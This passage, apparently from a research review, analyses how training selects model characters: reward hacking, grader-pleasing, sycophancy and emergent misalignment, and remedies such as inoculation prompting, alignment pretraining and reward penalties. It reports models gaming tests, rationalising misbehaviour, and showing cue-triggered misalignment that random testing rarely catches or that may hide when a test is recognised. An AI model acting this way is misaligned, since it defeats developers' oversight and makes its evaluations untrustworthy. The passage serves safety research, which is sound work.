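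Betley suggests, with less confidence, that a stronger good character leads to more motivated reasoning, because the model has more to explain away. The evidence is that Claude gets the most character training and, in Betley's view, has the worst rationalisations. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how often models' answers fell on whichever side of a threshold led to a good outcome. Claude's answers were biased towards that side, though it often claimed in its reasoning that the threshold had no influence. But Claude models were less biased when they reasoned more, the opposite of what we would expect if the reasoning produced the bias. Claude also differs from rival models in many ways besides character training.

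### One character that pleases every grader?

The rival explanation is that one character works out what each grader wants and supplies it. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints increasingly followed the grader, which supports this view. Betley's account does not easily explain why models talk more about graders as training continues. Betley assigns about 30% probability to one possible answer, that "the grader would want this" is another all-purpose excuse. An Assistant trained on a written constitution would find it awkward to claim that cheating is right, but a constitution doesn't list graders' preferences, so the model can claim anything about them.

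Bronson Schoen, who worked on the o3 study, replied in the comments on *RL creates split personas* that this is probably part of the explanation. Models sometimes reason that a grader rewards breaking an explicit rule, even after they have correctly worked out how the grader will score the task. But Schoen pointed out that reasoning about graders also raises reward when there is no misbehaviour to excuse, so training can reinforce it even if it never serves as an excuse.

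Schoen also denied that grader-pleasing has to be the same everywhere. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs, and suggest that a model might follow its sense of what users like in chat but reason about graders in agentic tasks. So both sides accept that behaviour depends on context. They disagree about whether, in a graded context, the model uses a representation of the grader to choose what to do, or the context directly triggers behaviour that was rewarded there in training.

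Late o3 checkpoints changed their coding style to suit a grader that they had only read about. A model with only reflexes should not respond to a preference that no grader ever rewarded. Some other models called themselves Hitler under an instruction that forbade it, although meaningless cues should not affect a model that acts on its idea of what its grader wants. That training involved no grader, so the grader-pleasing view need not account for the case, and Schoen doesn't claim that the view explains all misbehaviour. Betley's counterexample is a model trained to answer with a single token whenever the prompt contains the word "banana". It seems unlikely that such a model imagines a grader who wants this.

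Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also favours reflexes, attributing most misbehaviour in current models to "subconscious" drives and heuristics combined with motivated reasoning, rather than to a goal that the model actively pursues. The idea of split characters can explain too much. A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* asked what could falsify it, since any new result can count as one more split. Schoen was similarly unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted in advance about grader-pleasing.

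The two views are compatible if the character that training selects for graded tasks is itself an evaluator-modeller. Hacker-Opus fits this combination well.

### Experiments that would separate the two views

Betley proposes starting with a model that often reasons about graders and rewarding it for using very simple language whenever a user mentions a giraffe. If the model then reasons that the grader wants simple language after giraffes, it has made the new behaviour part of what it believes about the grader. If it writes simply without this reasoning, it is more likely to have learned a reflex. Betley also proposes asking a model what its grader wants after it has learned some behaviour by reasoning about the grader. A correct answer would suggest that the model uses the grader's preferences as a concept.

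A model's statements could mislead in either test, so adding the contrastive method from the o3 study would help. After the giraffe training, researchers could use documents to teach one copy of the model that graders now prefer elaborate language when giraffes come up, and another copy that graders still prefer simple language. A grader-pleaser should write elaborately in the first copy and simply in the second, while a character tied to the cue should write simply in both. Running the same test on prompts that look like chat and on ones that look like graded coding tasks would show whether the result depends on context.

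### Which would be harder to catch?

A reward-seeker that is the same in every context undermines tests because it tries to pass them. Højmark and colleagues argue that it may score well on alignment evaluations and then behave unpredictably where no grader is present. Developers could still learn about it from any context where they control its beliefs about the grader.

A character that appears only in some contexts can escape detection without trying to hide. Suppose its cue appears in one prompt out of 10,000, and the model misbehaves 22% of the time when it does. A test with 1,000 random prompts would have about a 2% chance of finding any misbehaviour, but a million uses would produce about 22 cases. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that testers could guess the cues without knowing the training data. But developers know their own training environments and can build tests that closely resemble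 them. A character that merely reacts to cues should misbehave in such a test, whereas a reward-seeker might recognise the test and behave well.

Interviewing the model is less useful if it has learned different characters for different contexts, because the character that answers may not be the one being asked about. One commenter on Betley's post reported that models caught while cheating often answer honestly when asked whether they are doing what they should. Betley replied that the question is unlike anything in the environments where hacking is rewarded, so it brings out a character with no reason to lie. That character may also have learned to admit faults, and could confess to things the model never did. Another commenter suggested training models to predict their own behaviour accurately. Betley doubts that this would carry over from simple exercises to very different situations,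 because that would depend on the same character speaking in both.

If the split account is right, alignment training is also a less reliable remedy. Betley thinks more of it probably makes conditional misbehaviour harder to learn, but no amount may be enough while other environments keep rewarding that misbehaviour. The 10,000 harmless chats that nearly removed GPT-4o's hidden misalignment came after the insecure code, and no more insecure code followed to restore it. A developer who trains on hackable tasks and alignment data together would keep strengthening the hidden character in contexts the alignment data doesn't cover.

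## What changes which character best explains a high score?

Under the posterior-odds rule, a character gains weight if the base model often plays it or if its outputs score well. Developers can therefore try to change how common each character is, what earns reward, or how strongly reward counts. They can also change what an output implies about its writer, and which motives lie behind the high-scoring outputs the model learns from.

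### Giving the model an excuse

Insecure code suggests a malicious author only if nobody asked for it. Inoculation prompting relies on this. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or permits the unwanted behavior, then leaves it out when people use the model.

Suppose a malicious character slips a vulnerability into half the programs it writes, while a sincere helper does so in one of every thousand. Even if the malicious character is initially ten thousand times less likely than the helper, two vulnerable programs make it 25 times more likely. Suppose instead that the prompt asks for vulnerable examples for a security class, and the malicious character supplies them 95% of the time and the helper 90%. Two programs then barely change the odds, but about 170 would make the characters equally likely if the examples are independent evidence about one shared character.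 A good inoculation prompt therefore has to make the helper almost exactly as likely as the malicious character to write the training output.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the method on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

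They then used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, on reward hacks, or on unpopular tastes in art and music. All three datasets normally cause emergent misalignment, and the prompt greatly reduced it for each, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The security class excuses the act, whereas this prompt makes a malicious character expected in that context, so the training examples are less surprising and change the model less in other contexts.

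The meaning of the instruction matters. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not flaws had no such effect. The team also taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. The equivalent prompt for capital letters, "You are Alice", worked less well.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested four kinds of flawed training data. In one, every example was a program that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, Qwen 2 7B wrote correct programs more often after this training than before, presumably because it still learned syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write in C#, worked much less well.

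Their paper also sketches a theory. Let T_data be the strength of a trait that the training data calls for, and T_prompt the strength that the untrained model already shows when given the instruction. Then

change in the trait without the instruction = k · (T_data − T_prompt)

where k measures how well learning carries over to prompts without the instruction. If the data shows a trait at 90 on a scale of 100, the instruction already elicits 80, and k is 1, the trait rises by only 10. Instructions that elicit more of the trait before training should therefore inoculate better. In four of five cases they did, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained model ignored the instructions.

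The formula also applies to traits the developer wants to keep. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 mini against playfulness, it also failed to learn the empathy in the same data, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal. On arithmetic problems, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement with wrong answers, further evidence that these are separate habits.

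Both teams used supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the main evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation reduced the misalignment that came with reward hacking by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

The main objection is that inoculation may only hide a bad character until a cue brings it out. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. Harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" then drew misaligned answers from these models, but not from the original model or from models trained on secure code. Across all the system prompts tested, including the one from training, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%. The team also cites a small study by Bejjani, in which the prompts that inoculated best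 were the strongest triggers afterwards. We would expect this if the instruction only ties the malicious character to a context. The insecure code would still be evidence for that character, but mostly when the prompt resembles the one in training.

Anthropic's results may be better because its model wrote its own training outputs, with the instruction present, and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on a model's own outputs and including reasoning both reduce the hidden misalignment, though training on its own outputs helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. When MacDiarmid's team added the permission to finished episodes and fine-tuned on them, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that inoculation works better for acts that human text associates less strongly with malice, and hacking a test is milder than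 adopting a Nazi persona.

Inoculation could also replace one unwanted character with another. In one prompt, Wichers and colleagues told the model that it was "being judged based on whether your code makes the test below pass". This removes the suggestion of malice but encourages the model to think about its judge. They measured hacking and general capability, but not whether such prompts make evaluator-modelling more common.

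### Changing what the model expects of an AI

Developers could also make bad characters rarer before reward training begins. A base model learns about AI systems from what people write about them, so training it on different writing should change its prior.

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, generated two sets of documents. One described a world in which Claude often hacks its reward, and the other a world in which it never does. Neither contained an example of a hack. The team continued training base models on one set or the other, then gave them office-style tasks that tempted them to cut corners:

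| | No documents | "Claude hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked, XL model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Hacked, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoned about reward, XL model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoned about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The second set of documents reduced hacking but slightly increased reasoning about reward. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A developer who explains good behaviour this way may be describing a character that behaves well to satisfy its evaluator, rather than one that sincerely wants to help.

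Realistic later training removed most of the harm. Attempts to overwrite the tests fell to about zero. The increase in deception also disappeared, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning, from 0.1% to 1.5%, under one training scheme. Weaker effects on hacking and sycophancy sometimes remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

But a change in the prior can matter even when ordinary tests don't detect it. In another experiment, the team gave the models supervised fine-tuning after training them on the documents, and the models then hardly ever sought reward. The team next trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All the models hacked more, but those trained on documents saying that Claude hacks sought reward substantially more often. The posterior-odds rule predicts this. Suppose the documents raise a reward-seeker's prior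 odds from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Ordinary tests would hardly ever reveal the reward-seeker at either level. If reward then multiplies the odds by 10,000, the reward-seeker ends up with 9% of the weight without the documents and 50% with them.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the prior on a larger scale. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. In two versions, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behaved either well or badly. They then asked each base model to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant. The table gives the share of bad choices:

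| Training data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones, and it worked on scenarios the documents hadn't covered. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Most of the benefit remained when the team added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training. Scores on seven capability tests fell by an average of 2–4 percentage points.

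Priors alone don't explain all the results. After later training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which already represents bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train out of it. The questions had only two options and needed no long reasoning, so they measure what the model expects of an AI assistant more than what it would do in a long task. The good examples did not protect the models against emergent misalignment, and the team did not test reinforcement learning.

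The effect of even a large change in the prior may not last through training with a weak penalty. A fall from 45% to 9% divides the odds of the bad choice by about eight. In the example with the 0.2 bonus, making the evaluator-modeller eight times rarer would only raise its takeover point from a β of about 20 to about 31. A better prior helps most when training stops early, when the model rarely samples the bad character, or when the good and bad characters get similar scores.

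### Correcting the reward

If the reward favours the wrong character, the direct remedy is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. They subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the user holds a false belief and the answer agrees with it.

As before, let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among correcting ones. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement stays as common as it was in the base model when the new m₁ equals m₀, which gives their Theorem 6:

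λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀) }

If ordinary training would not have increased agreement, the penalty is zero. Otherwise, the penalty returns agreement to exactly the base model's level. Of all the distributions that don't raise agreement above that level, the result has the smallest KL divergence from the one ordinary training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the model learns from the reward.

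The right penalty depends on β. In the earlier example of rare but excellent corrections, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.51 at β = 1 and none at β = 5, where the corrections already outweigh agreement. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts. This version keeps agreement constant only on average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts.

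The penalty also leaves the base model's own sycophancy in place, which was substantial in tests of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. A developer who wanted less sycophancy would need a larger penalty.

A harder problem is reliably detecting agreement with a false belief, which training requires. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language-model judge, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's activations. They did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar signal. They also warn that any detector will make mistakes that training can exploit, since a model can endorse a belief by what it leaves out of an answer.

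For instance, suppose half the base model's answers agree with the user, and the reward makes m₁ a hundred times larger than m₀. The correct penalty would cancel this advantage. If the detector misses a random tenth of the agreeing answers, those keep the full advantage, and agreement rises to 92% of all answers. The detector misses about nine tenths of these agreeing answers, so the penalty has replaced the blunt sycophant with a subtler one.

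Hubinger and colleagues propose changing the form of the reward instead. One option is to cap it, which prevents a few extreme scores from dominating. As with the easy test, this protects a sincere helper mainly if the helper often reaches the cap. Another option is to reward the log of the probability that a rater would approve, which at β = 1 amounts to ordinary conditioning on approval. If the helper's answers always have a 90% chance of approval and the evaluator-modeller's are certain to get it, the evaluator-modeller's odds improve by only a factor of 1.1. At β = 50, however, the factor is nearly 200, so this reward helps only if β stays near 1. Even then, it conditions on approval, which a sycophant may explain as well as a sincere helper does.

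A developer could also condition on a chosen level of reward instead of the highest one. In the example with the 0.2 bonus, conditioning on a score of exactly 1 gives the sincere helper 88% of the weight and eliminates the evaluator-modeller, which always earns 1.2. A cleverer evaluator-modeller might aim for exactly 1 and always hit it, but it would still get less than 2% of the weight. The helper keeps most of the weight because it often earns that score. This protection is weakest for scores the model rarely earns, and developers usually train a model to get results it can't yet produce often.

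### Reducing the pressure

A stronger KL penalty makes the model less likely to learn rare characters, but it also keeps the model's abilities closer to what they were originally. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* lists KL regularisation as a possible remedy but warns that it affects more than motives, so it may reduce capability and be easy to evade. The post gives no measurements.

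The hard test, which the sincere helper passes once in a thousand attempts and the evaluator-modeller half the time, illustrates the cost. The last two columns show what happens if the helper can pass one time in ten:

| β | Pass rate | Evaluator-modeller's weight | Pass rate, abler helper | Evaluator-modeller's weight, abler helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 1% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 44% | 3% |
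| 5 | 47% | 40% | 94% | 5% |
| 10 | 99% | 83% | over 99.9% | 5% |

With the weaker helper, no setting of the penalty β gives both a high pass rate and a low weight for the evaluator-modeller, because that character produces most of the passes. With the more capable helper, even setting the penalty low does little harm. In this example, teaching the helper to do the task before rewarding success, or starting with easier tasks, would help more than any choice of β.

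The limited evidence from fine-tuning also favours more selective methods. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences against emergent misalignment, including a KL penalty. The best defence mixed in ordinary instruction data, using examples chosen to be likely under an aligned model and unlikely under a misaligned one. Such examples directly strengthen the evidence for an aligned character over a misaligned one. But in their own experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary data can leave misalignment that appears only when a cue is present.

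### Choosing which motives get practice

Reward can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same output, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space* treats this as an opportunity. During reinforcement learning, a model explores different reasons for acting as well as different actions. If it tries a rewarded action for good reasons more often than for bad ones, training should strengthen the good reasons. Favoring good reasons need not keep the model from any high-scoring action, so training puts less pressure on the model to get around it than to get around a ban on certain actions.

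The post suggests prompting the model to think of itself in a certain way while it works, discarding episodes with unwanted reasoning, limiting how far the model's activations move along directions linked to character, and giving it a way to report tasks that can be hacked. A model that can report such tasks could treat a faulty test as a defect instead of a chance to hack it.

The main objection, also raised in the post, is that training may change only what the model says about its motives. A model could learn to describe every act as helpful while something else drives its behaviour. If developers discard episodes because a judge rejects the reasoning, they also reward reasoning that hides what the judge checks for. To avoid this, one commenter proposed letting training change the character but storing those changes in a separate part of the network that developers can monitor and later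 remove. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this. By the post's own account, existing experiments don't separate the effect of motives from the effect of actions.

Developers who check only the final answers can still train a model to hack more, as the closest experiment shows. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout asked GPT-4o mini to solve programming problems with a system prompt that encouraged it to hack the tests. They discarded every solution that hacked the tests and trained models on the honest ones, with the encouraging prompt removed. This training made GPT-4o hack more, even though every final answer in the data was honest.

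The reasoning behind those answers suggests an explanation. In the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, its authors replied that half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that one of the tests was wrong. Once the prompt is removed, these look like the thoughts of a character who considers special-casing the tests without being asked. Inoculation gives the model an excuse for a bad act, and this procedure does the opposite by removing the prompt that excused these suspicious thoughts. In every model the team trained, removing the prompt led to more hacking than keeping it.

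GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after the training, probably because the honest answers affected them more than the suspicious thoughts did. The dataset had only 146 examples. The researchers checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks that their automated judge had missed, but a few more could remain. One commenter pointed out that training on the answers without the reasoning would be a better test of the cause. The model also learned to imitate the written reasoning directly, so the result is weaker evidence about motives that never appear in the text. Finally, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on correct outcomes might have a different effect.

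Azarbal and colleagues later reversed the procedure. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Azarbal's team generated answers with prompts that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model on those answers as if the prompts had permitted it. The model learned to resist misbehaving even when its instructions allowed it. In terms of conditioning, good conduct is better evidence of a good character when the prompt doesn't demand it.
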